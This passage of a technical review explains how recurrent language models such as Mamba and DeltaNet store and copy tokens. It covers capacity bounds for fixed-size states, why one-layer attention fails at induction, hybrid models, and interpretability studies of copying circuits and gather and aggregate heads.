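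Decay cannot be the main reason the models copy recent tokens more accurately here, because DeltaNet has no decay and does so too. In the larger test, DeltaNet copied 87.6% of the first eighth of the string and 92.9% of the last eighth. Gated DeltaNet copied 85.3% and 90.6%, and its learned decay was so weak that switching it off left overall accuracy unchanged.

The example with two keys suggests where the preference comes from. Each delta-rule write removes part of every older pair whose key overlaps with the new one. If the keys point in random directions, a write with strength $\beta$ removes on average a fraction $\beta/d$ of an older pair. With 128-entry keys and full write strength, about 37% of a pair would remain after 128 more writes and almost nothing after 1,000. DeltaNet could not have recalled 3,442 pairs at full write strength, so it almost certainly learned to write much more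 weakly on long lists.

The pretrained model Falcon Mamba 7B recalls statements near the beginning (primacy) and end (recency) of a list more accurately than those in the middle. Airlangga, AlQuabeh and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba*, gave the model lists of 8 to 128 short statements such as "Mike likes Sara", then asked it to complete one of them. They checked their findings on a second Mamba model with 1.4 billion parameters.

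They attribute the recency effect to decay, since the latest statements have gone through the fewest decay steps. To test this, they inserted random tokens between the list and the question. Accuracy fell at every position, but most at the recent ones. This would make sense if channels decay at different rates. A short run of filler would clear the fast-decaying channels, which hold only the most recent statements, while the slow ones would keep their contents.

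To study primacy, Airlangga and colleagues looked for long-memory channels, defined as channels where at least 70% of an early token's contribution survives to the end of the list in more than 70% of the state entries. These channels were concentrated in a few layers, especially layer 17. In the three layers with the most long-memory channels, the researchers set those channels' decay factors to zero at the first statement, so that its information could not pass through. Recall of the first statement dropped sharply. Doing the same to an equal number of randomly chosen channels had little effect.

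This is good causal evidence that the model needs its long-memory channels to recall the first statement. It doesn't explain why the model recalls the first statement better than the tenth, which the same channels could also carry. Mamba starts with an empty state, which may favour early statements. When Airlangga and colleagues instead filled the state of layer 31 with random values at the start, recall improved in the middle of the list and the recall curve became flatter. The experiment does not show how an empty state would favour early statements.

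The dip in the middle was deeper when every statement used the same verb than when each had its own. Airlangga and colleagues link this to the step size, which they argue shifts towards faster forgetting when the input repeats. Interference between similar keys could also deepen the dip, without any change in forgetting. "Mike likes" and "Olivier likes" share a word, so their keys probably overlap more than those of "Mike loves" and "Olivier hates". A unique verb also gives the model a second cue to the right statement. Holding the step size constant while varying the verbs would separate the two explanations.

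## What a fixed-size state cannot copy

Better update rules and sharper matching can raise the number of tokens a recurrent layer recalls, but only up to a limit. A fixed-size memory has a fixed number of possible configurations, while the number of texts it might have to reproduce grows exponentially with their length.

### Counting states against strings

Jelassi and colleagues turned this argument into a theorem. It applies to any model that keeps a state from a finite set, updates it at each token, and computes the next token from the state alone. Mamba, linear attention, DeltaNet and the LSTM all fit. The model can have any number of parameters and do any amount of computation in each update. Its task is to read $L$ random tokens from a vocabulary of $D$, followed by a copy marker, and then reproduce the full string.

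After the marker, the model receives no input except its own output. Everything it writes therefore follows from the state it was in at the marker, and two strings that lead to the same state produce the same copy. Each state leads to one output string, so a model with $|\mathcal{S}|$ possible states can copy at most $|\mathcal{S}|$ of the $D^L$ strings. Since all strings are equally likely,

$$\text{error} \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{|\mathcal{S}|}{D^L}$$

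Jelassi and colleagues state the theorem with a strict inequality, but their proof gives "at least", which must be correct because a model with one state for every string could copy without error.

The state size $S$ is the number of entries in the state. If each entry holds $p$ bits, the number of possible states is $|\mathcal{S}| = 2^{pS}$. For example, ten one-bit entries give 1,024 possible states. That is enough to record any of the 676 two-letter strings, but at most 1,024 of the 17,576 three-letter strings, so a model with this state could copy three random letters correctly at most about 5.8% of the time.

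Perfect copying requires a state of at least $L \log_2 D$ bits, and each missing bit halves the best possible success rate. A model that is ten bits short can copy at most one string in 1,024. The error is the fraction of whole strings copied incorrectly, so the theorem rules out reliable perfect copies of long strings but doesn't imply that accuracy on individual tokens will fall sharply.

Stacking layers doesn't avoid the limit, because extra depth helps with copying only by adding state. Cooper, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2026) proved in *Expressivity-Efficiency Tradeoffs for Hybrid Sequence Models* that several recurrent layers in sequence behave like one layer whose state combines all of theirs. The size of the combined state in bits is the sum of the individual layers' state sizes.

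### The ceiling and the measured capacity

The limit on how much a fixed-size state can copy is high. Jelassi and colleagues give the example of a state with 1,000 numbers of 32 bits each, which holds 32,000 bits. A random token from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes about 15.6 bits, so the state has room for about 2,000 of them.

Trained layers store far less than the ceiling. In Lindqvist and Orvieto's experiments, a layer recalled about one pair for every 32 state entries, so 1,000 entries would hold about 31 pairs. The table compares some of their results with the ceiling, assuming 32 bits per entry. For the pairs, the ceiling counts only the bits in the answers.

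| Task | State entries | Bits per token or answer | Ceiling | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall of pairs | 1,024 | 12 | 2,730 | about 32 |
| Copying random tokens | 1,024 | 12 | 2,730 | about 34 |
| Copying random tokens, large layer | 131,072 | 15 | 280,000 | 3,743 |

The ceiling is 75 to 85 times the measured value in each row. With 16-bit entries, it would be about 40 times the measured value. The large layer had only 4,096 tokens to copy, so its capacity may be somewhat higher than the value measured.

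So large a distance suggests that these layers run into interference long before they run out of bits. The theorem allows any update, including one that treats the whole state as a single long number and appends each token as another digit. Linear attention instead adds overlapping products together and reads them with one multiplication. This limits capacity even when the stored matrix is as good as possible. *Factual recall in linear associative memories* (2026) studies a $d \times d$ matrix trained to map $p$ inputs to $p$ targets, with each correct target outscoring all the others. The largest possible $p$ satisfies

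$$\frac{p \log p}{d^2} = \frac{1}{2}$$

If the logarithm is natural, this gives about 1,160 pairs for a 128 × 128 matrix, or one for every 14 entries. That is a little over twice the density of the trained recurrent layers, but still far below the ceiling. The comparison is rough, because training can adjust this matrix to all the pairs at once, whereas a recurrent layer writes them one after another. But it suggests that most of the gap between the trained layers and the ceiling comes from linear storage and reading, and much less from imperfect training.

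Capacity still grows almost in proportion to the number of entries in the state. *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory* (2026) cites a proof that a memory which adds up its pairs, as plain linear attention does, can store $n$ of them once $d^2$ is well above $n(\log n)^4$. *Triadic Linear Attention* (2026) tests enlarging the state with a third dimension. In a small two-layer model, each doubling of the state roughly doubled the number of pairs the model could recall, and a state 16 times as large took only 8% more parameters. For present architectures, adding entries is therefore a more reliable way to increase capacity than trying to store more in each entry.

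### How a two-layer Transformer copies

Jelassi and colleagues also proved that a small Transformer can copy very long strings. Their construction uses the same n-gram lookup that their trained Transformer appeared to use. It is an induction circuit that matches the last $n$ tokens instead of only the last one.

The table shows what a lookup with a cue of one or two letters would find at each position in the string g h q g c r.

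| Position | Value | Key, one letter | Key, two letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | g | – | – |
| 2 | h | g | – |
| 3 | q | h | g h |
| 4 | g | q | h q |
| 5 | c | g | q g |
| 6 | r | c | g c |

Suppose the model has already copied g h q g. With one-letter cues, the query g matches the keys of both h and c. With two-letter cues, the query q g matches only the key of c, which is the correct next letter.

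The first layer builds these keys. Its heads use Hard-ALiBi, a positional encoding that restricts a head to a fixed number of recent tokens. One head averages the last two token vectors, another the last three, and so on. Three times the average of the last three, minus twice the average of the last two, gives the token vector two places back. Subtracting averages this way lets the layer put the previous $n$ tokens, in order, into the key at each position. The value is the token at that position, and the query consists of the $n$ most recent tokens, including the current one.

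The second layer needs one head that ignores position and compares the query with every key. A key that matches the query in every token gets a score of $n$, and any other key gets a lower score. Multiplying all scores by a large constant before the softmax puts nearly all the weight on the full match, so the head outputs the token stored there. At the start of the copy, the model has not yet written $n$ tokens, so the construction uses special position markers for the first few.

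The construction works unless the string contains the same $n$-gram twice. For random strings this is unlikely. Any two given $n$-grams are the same with probability $D^{-n}$, and there are fewer than $L^2$ pairs to consider, so

$$\text{error} < L^2 D^{-n}$$

This bound gave an error below 1% for five-letter cues in a 300-letter string. In a string of a million letters, the cue needs 10 letters to keep the error below 1%. The model's width grows in proportion to $n \log D$, so it grows only logarithmically with the string's length.

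Repetition is more of a problem in real text than in random strings. Legal boilerplate and program code often repeat long passages word for word, and a lookup of this kind can continue from the wrong copy unless its cue is longer than the repeated passage. The theorem covers this case because it bounds the error by the probability of a repeated $n$-gram under whatever distribution the strings come from. However, the required width then depends on how repetitive the text is, so the logarithmic figure no longer applies.

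Comparisons that quote the logarithmic width often leave out the KV cache, which is more than 3,000 times as large for a million letters as for 300. Jelassi and colleagues note this growth and say it is close to the best possible, because their other theorem shows that any model needs memory proportional to the length. The two results compare a model whose memory grows with the text to one with fixed memory, so they do not show that softmax attention stores text more compactly.

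### Recall, and why a chain of thought doesn't help

Associative recall requires the model to output only one token at a time, so counting output strings no longer gives a limit. The model still needs a similar amount of memory, because it must be able to answer any possible query. If two lists with the same cues but different answers lead to the same state, the model gives the same reply for both when queried on a cue whose answers differ, and that reply is wrong for at least one list. Each combination of answers therefore needs its own state, so the state needs at least $kb$ bits to store $k$ answers of $b$ bits each.

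In the paper that introduced Based, *Simple linear attention language models balance the recall-throughput tradeoff* (2024), Simran Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues proved a bound of this kind for MQAR. If the entries of its state are bounded, any recurrent model that solves the task on $N$ tokens needs a state whose size in bits grows at least in proportion to $N$. They also trained six architectures on sequences of 256 tokens and tested them on sequences of 1,024 tokens with up to 256 pairs. Within each architecture, a larger state almost always improved recall. But at equal state size, the architectures differed considerably, with Mamba well ahead of H3 and Hyena. The bound is the same for all of them, so it does not explain those differences.

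For models with fixed filters, Simran Arora and colleagues proved a separate limit on depth. If each token is a binary code of $d$ bits, BaseConv needs on the order of $\log(2d)$ layers to solve MQAR, while attention needs a constant number. This result depends on the encoding. Trained models learn their own token vectors, and in the *Zoology* experiments two-layer H3, Hyena and BaseConv models solved MQAR once they were wide enough.

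In *RNNs are not Transformers (Yet)*, Wen, Dang and Lyu (2024) studied theoretically whether models do better with a chain of thought, which is intermediate text a model writes before its answer. They considered four tasks: returning the token at a given position, associative recall, recall with a cue of several tokens, and deciding whether a token occurs more than a given number of times. If a recurrent model's memory grows more slowly than the input, it fails at all four tasks once the input is long enough, however much intermediate text it writes. Transformers with a constant number of layers and constant width can solve all four.

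Writing notes doesn't help the model recover what its state has lost, because everything it writes comes from that state and the query. If two lists leave the model in the same state, its notes can't show which one it read. Wen and colleagues stress that their theorem does not rule out recall in recurrent models, but it means that the longest text these models can search reliably grows in proportion to the size of their state.

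The same limit applies to some tasks that do not look like recall. Wen and colleagues use the problem of deciding whether a graph is a tree, which means that exactly one path connects any two nodes. They encode a string of bits as a graph with two hubs. Each bit becomes a node that links to one hub if the bit is 0 and to the other if it is 1. A final edge joins two neighbouring bit nodes. This edge connects the two halves into a tree if the bits differ, and closes a loop within one half if they are equal. The answer therefore depends on whether those two bits are equal, but the model receives the final edge only after the rest of the graph, so it must already have stored information about all the bits.

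Small trained models matched this prediction. Wen and colleagues trained Mamba and Transformer models with 0.5 to 2 million parameters on graphs of 16, 32 and 64 nodes. Neither architecture learned the task without a chain of thought. Both improved with one, but Mamba's accuracy fell sharply as the graphs grew, and the Transformers did better throughout.

### Why one attention layer is not enough

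Unlimited memory alone does not produce an induction head either. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) proved in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* that a one-layer Transformer with $h$ heads, width $m$ and $p$ bits of precision can return the token that followed the latest earlier occurrence of the current one only if $hmp$ grows at least in proportion to the sequence length $n$. A two-layer Transformer can do this with a constant number of heads, constant width and about $\log n$ bits of precision.

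Their proof uses a game from communication theory. Alice has $k$ random bits, and Bob has a position from 1 to $k$. Alice sends Bob one message, and he must then name the bit at his position. Since Alice doesn't know the position, her message must contain at least $k$ bits.

Sanford and colleagues turn the game into a sequence of the symbols 0, 1 and ?. Alice's bits fill every second place. Bob puts a ? in front of the bit he wants and a 0 in front of each of the others, and the sequence ends with another ?. For example, if Alice has 1 0 1 and Bob wants the second bit, the sequence is 0 1 ? 0 0 1 ?. An induction head at the final ? returns the token after the earlier ?, which is the bit Bob wants.

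In a single attention layer, the key and value at each position depend only on the position and its token. Alice's tokens therefore contribute the same amounts to the softmax sums wherever Bob puts his ?. For each head, she can send Bob the weighted average of her values and the logarithm of their total weight, and he can add his own terms to complete the layer's output. The message takes about $hmp$ bits. If the layer solved the task with a smaller $hmp$ than $k$ requires, Alice and Bob could win the game with a message shorter than the minimum needed to win, which is impossible.

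This theorem formalizes the problem in the A B C A example, where the key at B contains no information about A. The proof fails if the model has a previous-token head, because the keys at Alice's positions then also depend on Bob's tokens. It also fails if the model has a short convolution, which is consistent with Allen-Zhu's finding that a one-layer Transformer could copy at much smaller width with Canon layers. *Separations in the Representational Capabilities of Transformers and Recurrent Architectures* (2024) gives evidence that arguments of this type cannot yield similar bounds for two-layer Transformers.

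*The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* (2026) points out that results like this one limit a combination of resources, so they don't rule out a wide enough one-layer model. This also agrees with Allen-Zhu's experiment, where a wide enough single layer could copy without Canon layers.

The sequences in this proof are easy for a recurrent model with a short convolution. As in the fixed-trigger test, there are so few symbols that a list of their latest successors takes only a few bits. A one-layer Transformer keeps all the tokens but cannot pair them efficiently. The convolution makes pairing easy, so the recurrent layer is limited instead by how many pairs its state can store.

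### What the bounds leave open

All the limits on recurrent models assume that the text could be any string of tokens, but ordinary text is far more predictable than that. Lindqvist and Orvieto's 340-million-parameter softmax model had an average loss of 2.39 nats, or about 3.4 bits, on ordinary tokens of held-out web text. A random token from its 32,000-token vocabulary takes 15 bits. A state that encoded text as efficiently as this model predicts it could therefore hold more than four times as many tokens of text as random tokens. The copying theorem still applies, but the number of likely strings is much smaller than $D^L$. No experiment so far shows recurrent layers coming close to this efficiency.

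The recall bounds also assume that the query comes after the text, so they don't apply to the prefix-key version of n-gram lookup, on which Mamba did well. Presenting the prompt twice has a similar effect to putting the query first, because the model has seen the query by the second reading and needs to keep only the relevant part of the text. Repetition doesn't help with copying an entire text, because the model still has to hold all of it when it starts to write.

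Another way around the limit is to let the model search the prompt with a tool. Wen and colleagues proved that a small linear recurrent model can solve all four of their retrieval tasks if it can run regular-expression searches, which find text that fits a pattern. A tool that only returns the token after a given cue is not enough. For example, when every second token is the same, as in x a x b x c, searching for what follows x cannot retrieve the token at a chosen position. Wen and colleagues offer the search tool as a way to locate the bottleneck and note that no training data for it exists.

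The bounds also don't apply to a task that fits in the state. Jelassi and colleagues say that the larger pretrained Mamba models had enough bits to store the passages of web text they failed to copy, so the theorem cannot explain those failures. They must come from limits on what the layer can represent with its update rule, or from what it learns to store during training.

### Adding attention back

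If the missing ability is searching the text, a model may need attention only for searching. Wen and colleagues proved that a linear recurrent model with a single Transformer layer on top can solve their four retrieval tasks at constant size without a chain of thought. Adding a chain of thought lets it decide whether a graph is a tree and, in principle, carry out any polynomial-time computation.

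The proof relies on an attention operation that finds the position whose vector agrees with the query in certain coordinates. For induction-like copying, the recurrent part can supply those coordinates by carrying each token one position forward, which takes very little memory. The attention layer can then match the current token and copy the token that followed its earlier occurrence. These are the two steps of the induction circuit, with the recurrence replacing the previous-token head. This doesn't contradict the lower bounds, because the attention layer adds a KV cache that grows with the text, but it saves memory because only one layer needs that cache.

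On the tree task, a Mamba model with one added attention layer did about as well as a Transformer. Wen and colleagues also tested language models of about 1.3 billion parameters on HotpotQA, whose questions each require two paragraphs from Wikipedia. They kept 350 questions that every model could answer from those two paragraphs, then mixed in up to six other paragraphs. The Mamba model's accuracy fell the most, while a hybrid with four attention layers did significantly better. When the two useful paragraphs always came last, the extra paragraphs hardly affected any model. Length alone therefore does not explain the drop, though this order also puts the evidence at the end, where a decaying state retains it best.

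These results show that a hybrid can do what a Transformer does. Cooper and colleagues looked for tasks where a hybrid does better than either pure type. In their selective copying task, some tokens are numbers, and the latest number gives the position, counted from the end, of the token to copy. After `a #3 b c d e`, the answer is `c`, the third token from the end. The latest number may be far back in the text, but the token to copy is always among the last $N$, where $N$ is the largest number allowed.

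A recurrent model can easily store the latest number, but it must also store the last $N$ tokens because a new number can arrive at any moment. With $M$ possible ordinary tokens, this takes at least about $N \log_2 M$ bits. A Transformer with a limited attention window can attend to tokens $N$ places back, but its windows together must span nearly the whole text to find the latest number. The hybrid uses a Mamba layer to carry the number forward and an attention layer with a window of about $N$ tokens to fetch the answer. Its width grows only logarithmically with vocabulary size and text length.

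Their other task adds a step to associative recall. Zeros and ones scattered through the text spell out the cue in binary, and the answer is the token that followed the cue's last occurrence. Cooper and colleagues construct a hybrid with one Mamba layer and two attention layers that succeeds 99% of the time on random text. The attention windows only need to span roughly as many tokens as there are in the vocabulary, because nearly every token appears at least once in a stretch of that length. Real text would need longer windows, since names and other rare words may not recur for thousands of tokens.

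Small trained models showed the same advantage. A hybrid with about 2,000 parameters was perfect at selective copying, while pure models with six times as many parameters reached about 90%. A hybrid with the attention layer first did no better than the pure models, presumably because attention had to act before the recurrence had supplied the number. On recall with a binary cue, three-layer hybrids passed 50% accuracy, and no pure model exceeded 40%.

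The advantage over Transformers depends on limiting the attention window. A Transformer with full attention can attend to the latest number wherever it is, but must store a KV cache for the entire text, so the theorem does not exclude it. The hybrids also did not win every comparison. When Cooper and colleagues trained 12-layer models on texts with different shares of binary digits and tested them on texts with 20% digits, the hybrid was best or tied for best in five of six cases. In the remaining case, where 90% of the training tokens were digits, the pure state-space model scored 86% and the hybrid 80%.

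## Copying circuits in pretrained recurrent models

The patching experiments on small models do not show how a model trained on ordinary text copies. Such a model could use another mechanism, or spread the copying over so many layers that no circuit stands out. Several groups have therefore looked for copying circuits in pretrained recurrent models with 130 million to 8 billion parameters. In most of these experiments, one or two layers account for much of the copying.

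### An induction circuit inside one layer

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, traced induction in a 24-layer Mamba model with 130 million parameters. They worked backwards from the prediction using path patching, a form of activation patching in which the replaced activation can affect the output only along chosen routes. The original text had the form A B … A, and the corrupted version replaced B with a different token.

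They first replaced the recurrent state just before the second A with the one from the corrupted run. They did this one layer at a time and blocked any effect that passed through the states of other layers. Replacing the state of layer 17 lowered the model's score for B the most. Layer 20 had a weaker effect, and the other layers had almost no effect.

Next they looked for the position at which B entered layer 17's state. The state depends on the convolution's output at every earlier position, so they replaced these outputs one by one. Only replacing the output at the position after B made a substantial difference. The four-token convolution at that position covers both A and B, and corrupting its input from either one changed the prediction significantly.

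In the text A B C A, the convolution in layer 17 therefore merges A and B at C's position, and the layer writes the pair into its state. At the second A, the layer then retrieves B. Corrupting the first A leaves B in place but breaks the match between the two As, so the resulting change is evidence that the model looks up the pair by content. This one layer meets the functional criterion for an induction-head analogue fairly well.

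Aryaman Arora and colleagues found that in small Mamba models, information about a cue usually entered the recurrence one position after the answer, but they corrupted only the cue. Wang and colleagues corrupted both the cue and the answer, and found that information about both enters from that position, at least in this model.

Wang and colleagues call the delay an "off-by-one" pattern. In a Transformer, the previous-token head forms the pair at B's position. Mamba's architecture would allow the same, because at B's position the filter already covers both A and B. They don't know why Mamba forms the pair one token later. They also acknowledge that they compared the two circuits only qualitatively and did not measure how similar the circuits are.

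Their broader comparison does have such a measure, but it is less informative about copying. They trained sparse autoencoders, small networks that break an activation into many features of which only a few are active at once, on this Mamba and on a Pythia Transformer of similar size. For each Pythia feature, they found the Mamba feature whose activity correlated most strongly with it over a million tokens. These correlations averaged 0.74, compared with 0.76 between two Pythia models trained from different random seeds. Architecture therefore seems to make little difference to the features a model learns. However, the closest matches were mostly simple features that respond to a single token, and two models can share those without copying in the same way.

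### Names stored one position late

The same delay appears in a larger Mamba model on a different task. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, studied a 48-layer model with 370 million parameters. In a typical prompt, Isaac, Lucas and Lauren "went to the office", and the text ends with "Lauren and Isaac gave a necklace to". The correct next word is "Lucas", the name that occurs only once. The model answered about 96% of such prompts correctly.

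This task requires the model to store several names and copy the right one into its prediction, so it tests many of the same mechanisms as induction. It is not induction itself. The prompt ends in "to", and the earlier "to" comes before "the", so an induction head would predict "the" rather than a name.

Three experiments by Ensign and Garriga-Alonso suggest that layer 39 is important. When they patched each layer's input with activations from a prompt with different names, layers 0 and 39 had the largest effects. The same two layers stood out when they set each layer's output to zero. The third experiment tested which layers need to move information between tokens. They corrupted the input to every layer's convolution, then restored one layer at a time, choosing the one that helped most, until accuracy reached about 90%. They always restored layer 39 first. Every final set of restored layers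 also included layer 15, but 82% of the sets did not include layer 0, so layer 0 probably operates mostly on individual tokens.

Layer 39's state seemed to start storing each name one position after the name itself. Either an earlier layer had already shifted the names, or layer 39's convolution did. To find out which, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso patched the convolution's input from each relative position separately. At the position after each name, the effect came from the input one token back, so the shift happens in layer 39's convolution.

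They could also control the answer by editing the input to the recurrence at that position. For each name, they averaged this input over 50 to 100 prompts, one position after the name. They then subtracted the average for one name and added the average for another, which made the model prefer the new name more than 95% of the time. The edit left the name's own position untouched, so the layer evidently reads the name from the position after it. This is stronger evidence than an ablation because the edit produces a specific new answer instead of just breaking the prediction.

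The swaps worked well among the first three name positions in the prompt, but much less well between those and the last two, where names are repeated. Layer 39 therefore represents first and repeated mentions differently. Its convolution is too short to detect whether a name is repeated. In this model it reaches back only two tokens, because its weights for the third are always zero, probably due to a bug in the training code. So although layer 39 is a bottleneck for the task, an earlier layer must have compared the names.

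Ensign and Garriga-Alonso do not know the reason for the shift either. Both pretrained models come from the original Mamba series and were trained on the Pile, so the delay could be peculiar to that series. But Aryaman Arora and colleagues separately trained small models on synthetic lists, and most of them showed the same delay, which makes this explanation less likely.

### Ablating channels and comparing states

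Two studies from 2026 examine repetition in pretrained recurrent models without tracing a circuit. The first provides causal evidence, and the second only a correlation.

Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Semantics*, built prompts from random tokens in which one anchor token recurs at regular intervals and comes last. They measured how much probability a model gives to the tokens that followed the earlier anchors, averaging over thousands of prompts to remove the effect of particular tokens. All seven models favoured these successors over other tokens in the prompt. Three were recurrent: the 130-million-parameter Mamba, a 7-billion-parameter Falcon Mamba, and RecurrentGemma, a hybrid that combines a linear recurrence with attention over recent tokens.

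The preference was clear but small. With three earlier anchors, Mamba gave each successor a probability of about 1%, whereas a perfect copier would give each one a third. The Transformer Llama-3.1-8B gave even less, so a low probability on these prompts does not mean that a model lacks an induction mechanism. Random tokens may provide little evidence that the sequence will repeat.

For the recurrent models, Bajaj and colleagues scored each channel by multiplying its activation by the gradient of the correct successor's log-probability, which estimates how much the prediction depends on that channel. They then zeroed the highest-scoring channels and, as a control, the same number of random ones. The table gives the reduction in recall in percent, so a negative number means recall improved.

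| Model | Top 1% | Random 1% | Top 5% | Random 5% | Top 10% | Random 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | 67.8 | −91.7 | 98.4 | 6.2 | 94.2 | 58.3 |
| Falcon Mamba | 11.2 | 35.7 | 92.6 | 11.0 | 90.4 | 38.5 |
| RecurrentGemma | −17.2 | 9.6 | 68.2 | 43.2 | 96.9 | 58.9 |

Removing the selected 5% of channels nearly eliminated recall in both Mamba models, while removing a random 5% had little effect. At 1%, the results were inconsistent, and in Falcon Mamba and RecurrentGemma, removing random channels reduced recall more than removing selected ones. At 10%, even random removal reduced recall considerably. The best evidence for a small set of copying channels therefore comes from the 5% removals, and it is weakest for RecurrentGemma, the hybrid model.

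A second task used a two-token cue. The prompt contained five triples, each consisting of a context token, the same anchor token and a target, with 200 random tokens between consecutive triples. It ended with one of the context tokens and the anchor. Because the anchor came before all five targets, the model also needed the context token to identify the right one. Mamba and Falcon Mamba were less reliable on this task than the other models, particularly for triples near the end of the prompt. In Mamba, removing the top 5% of channels reduced the signal by 64.1%, compared with 27.3% for random channels.

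These ablations show that recall depends on the selected channels, but not what the channels do. The score would also pick out channels that the model needs for any prediction, and the comparison with random channels does not rule this out. The ablations also do not distinguish between pairing, storage and lookup. Bajaj and colleagues say that the channels are not one-to-one equivalents of induction heads.

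In *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) found that Mamba's recurrent states were highly similar at matching positions in repeated sequences. They interpret this similarity as recognition of the repeated pattern. Based on the growing size of the state, they also report that induction in Mamba needs longer contexts than in Transformers and grows stronger as the text repeats.

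This is weak evidence for a copying mechanism, because a model that never copies could produce the same result. At matching positions, the latest tokens are the same, so the layer writes similar vectors into its state both times, as a fixed filter also would. A growing state shows that information accumulates, but not that the model uses it to predict the next token. Elsewhere in their study, Mohan and colleagues amplified activations in layer 20 of the same Mamba model that Wang and colleagues analysed, but they measured the effect on benchmark scores, not copying.

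### Gather heads and aggregate heads

Repeated tokens and short lists of names are simple cases, but a question about a longer prompt often requires a model to find a whole phrase and report something about it. In *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*, Bick, Xing and Gu (2025) studied this task in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters: Llama-3.1-8B (a Transformer), Falcon-Mamba-7B (which uses the original Mamba layer) and Llamba-8B (which uses Mamba-2).

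They started with MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. One of their examples asks for the central node of 802.11 wireless operations and offers these options:

- A. WPA
- B. Access Point
- C. WAP
- D. Access Port

The model must answer with a letter, so besides identifying an access point as the right answer, it has to find the option that contains it and output that option's letter.

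In Llama, two attention heads in consecutive layers do most of this retrieval. The gather head, in layer 16, attends from the line break at the end of each option to the option's other tokens. The line break after "Access Point" therefore comes to represent the whole option, including the letter B. The aggregate head, in layer 17, attends from the end of the prompt to the four line breaks and gives the most weight to the one that represents the correct option. Lieberum and colleagues had described similar heads in 2023 in Chinchilla, a Transformer with 70 billion parameters. Bick and colleagues extended the account to other retrieval tasks and to recurrent models.

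### Pruning layers, then heads

Bick and colleagues found these heads by removing as much of each model as they could without losing its MMLU score. They removed layers one at a time from the end of the network and tested each shortened model on MMLU and on six benchmarks of knowledge and common sense. The six benchmarks compare the probabilities of full answers, so they require little retrieval from the prompt. Scores on them declined steadily, while the MMLU score stayed roughly level until they removed one particular layer, then dropped sharply.

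The smallest model before that drop became the "minimal" model, which has about 4 billion parameters for Llama. Bick and colleagues then removed its layers one at a time, restoring each before removing the next. In all three models, removing either of the last two layers greatly reduced the MMLU score but barely affected the other benchmarks. They then zeroed individual heads in those two layers to find the ones that mattered, and removed the rest.

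The table gives MMLU accuracy in percent when different heads are kept in the last two layers. Random guessing scores 25%. Falcon-Mamba is based on Mamba-1, which has no heads in the usual sense, so its numbers refer to channels.

| Model | Gather + aggregate heads | Both kept | Only aggregate kept | Only gather kept | Neither kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1 + 1 | 66.3 | 24.4 | 25.6 | 25.6 |
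| Llamba-8B | 1 + 2 | 58.9 | 42.2 | 38.0 | 29.8 |
| Falcon-Mamba-7B | 4 + 4 | 52.3 | 35.9 | 39.4 | 25.0 |

In the pruned Llama, removing either head lowers the MMLU score from 66% to about 25%. The average on the other benchmarks stays at 39%, so the model loses little besides its ability to pick the correct answer's letter. Bick and colleagues conclude that MMLU largely measures retrieval in these models, because pruning kept Llama's MMLU score high but greatly reduced its performance on the other benchmarks.

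They describe a similar collapse in the recurrent models, but their figures show a milder one. With one stage missing, Llamba and Falcon-Mamba still score 36% to 42%, well above chance, so some of the retrieval must happen another way. For instance, earlier layers may already have condensed part of each option, which would give the aggregate heads something to read even without the gather heads.

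The pruned Llama keeps 98% of its score with a single aggregate head. Llamba needs two aggregate heads to keep 95%, and Falcon-Mamba needs four channels to keep 86%. Bick and colleagues take this as evidence that each recurrent head is weaker and that the models compensate by using more of them. The comparison is fair for Llamba, which has 32 heads per layer, like Llama, but less fair for Falcon-Mamba, where four channels are 0.05% of the 8,192 in the layer. As a share of the layer, retrieval is more concentrated in Falcon-Mamba than in Llama, though less effective.

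Llamba is also weaker evidence than Falcon-Mamba that different architectures learn the same mechanism. Its developers trained it to imitate Llama-3.1-8B, and its gather and aggregate heads are in the same two layers as Llama's, so it may have inherited the separation into gather and aggregate heads from Llama. Falcon-Mamba was not trained to imitate such a model, and its critical layers, 35 and 36 of 64, are also near the middle of the network.

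### Testing whether the pattern is sufficient

Ablation shows that certain heads are necessary, but not that they gather and aggregate. Bick and colleagues tested this by masking the heads' attention patterns in the pruned models. Each gather head could move information only within an option, to that option's last token, and each aggregate head could read only from those last tokens. For the recurrent models, they applied the same masks to the hidden attention matrices, which express the recurrence as weights between pairs of tokens.

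The masks did not reduce MMLU accuracy in any of the three models. The comparison is presumably with the pruned models before masking, because pruning alone had already lowered Falcon-Mamba's score by 14%. This result is the strongest evidence that recurrent models share the mechanism, because the masks block every other route through the last two layers. The earlier layers remained intact, however, so the test doesn't show how the models compute which option is right.

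The weights change abruptly from one token to the next in Llama, but more smoothly in the recurrent models. In the recurrent models, gather heads also take in tokens from beyond the option's boundaries, and aggregate heads give weight to the neighbours of line breaks as well as the line breaks.

Bick and colleagues attribute the smoothness to the recurrent state, which changes continuously and blurs boundaries. The formula for hidden attention makes this more concrete. For one entry of the state, the weights that position $i$ gives to two neighbouring tokens are in the ratio

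$$\frac{\alpha_{i,j}}{\alpha_{i,j+1}} = \frac{A_{j+1}\,B_j}{B_{j+1}}$$

because all the other factors cancel. The reading position $i$ has no influence on this ratio. To ignore everything before a boundary, the layer has to erase that entry when it reaches the boundary, before it knows what later tokens will need. To single out a line break, it has to write strongly there and hardly at all at the next token. The short convolution makes this harder, since the next few positions still contain a trace of the line break. A softmax head avoids both problems because it scores every token separately for each query and then exaggerates the differences.

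A real head combines many state entries, so it can produce sharper patterns than a single entry can. It is also doubtful that leakage lowers the recurrent models' scores. Bick and colleagues infer this from the attention maps and suggest that the stray weights add noise. But when the masks removed those weights, accuracy stayed the same instead of rising. The summaries themselves may be weak, or the aggregate heads may not choose among them sharply enough.

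### Beyond multiple choice

To check that the two Llama heads do more than pick letters, Bick and colleagues gave the full model short dictionaries with entries such as "scallops:84" and asked for the value of one key. With 20 entries, the intact model was 85.6% accurate. Accuracy fell to 76% without the gather head and to 62% without the aggregate head, and removing the aggregate head did more harm as the dictionary grew. Both heads contribute, but other heads in the full model can perform much of the same function.

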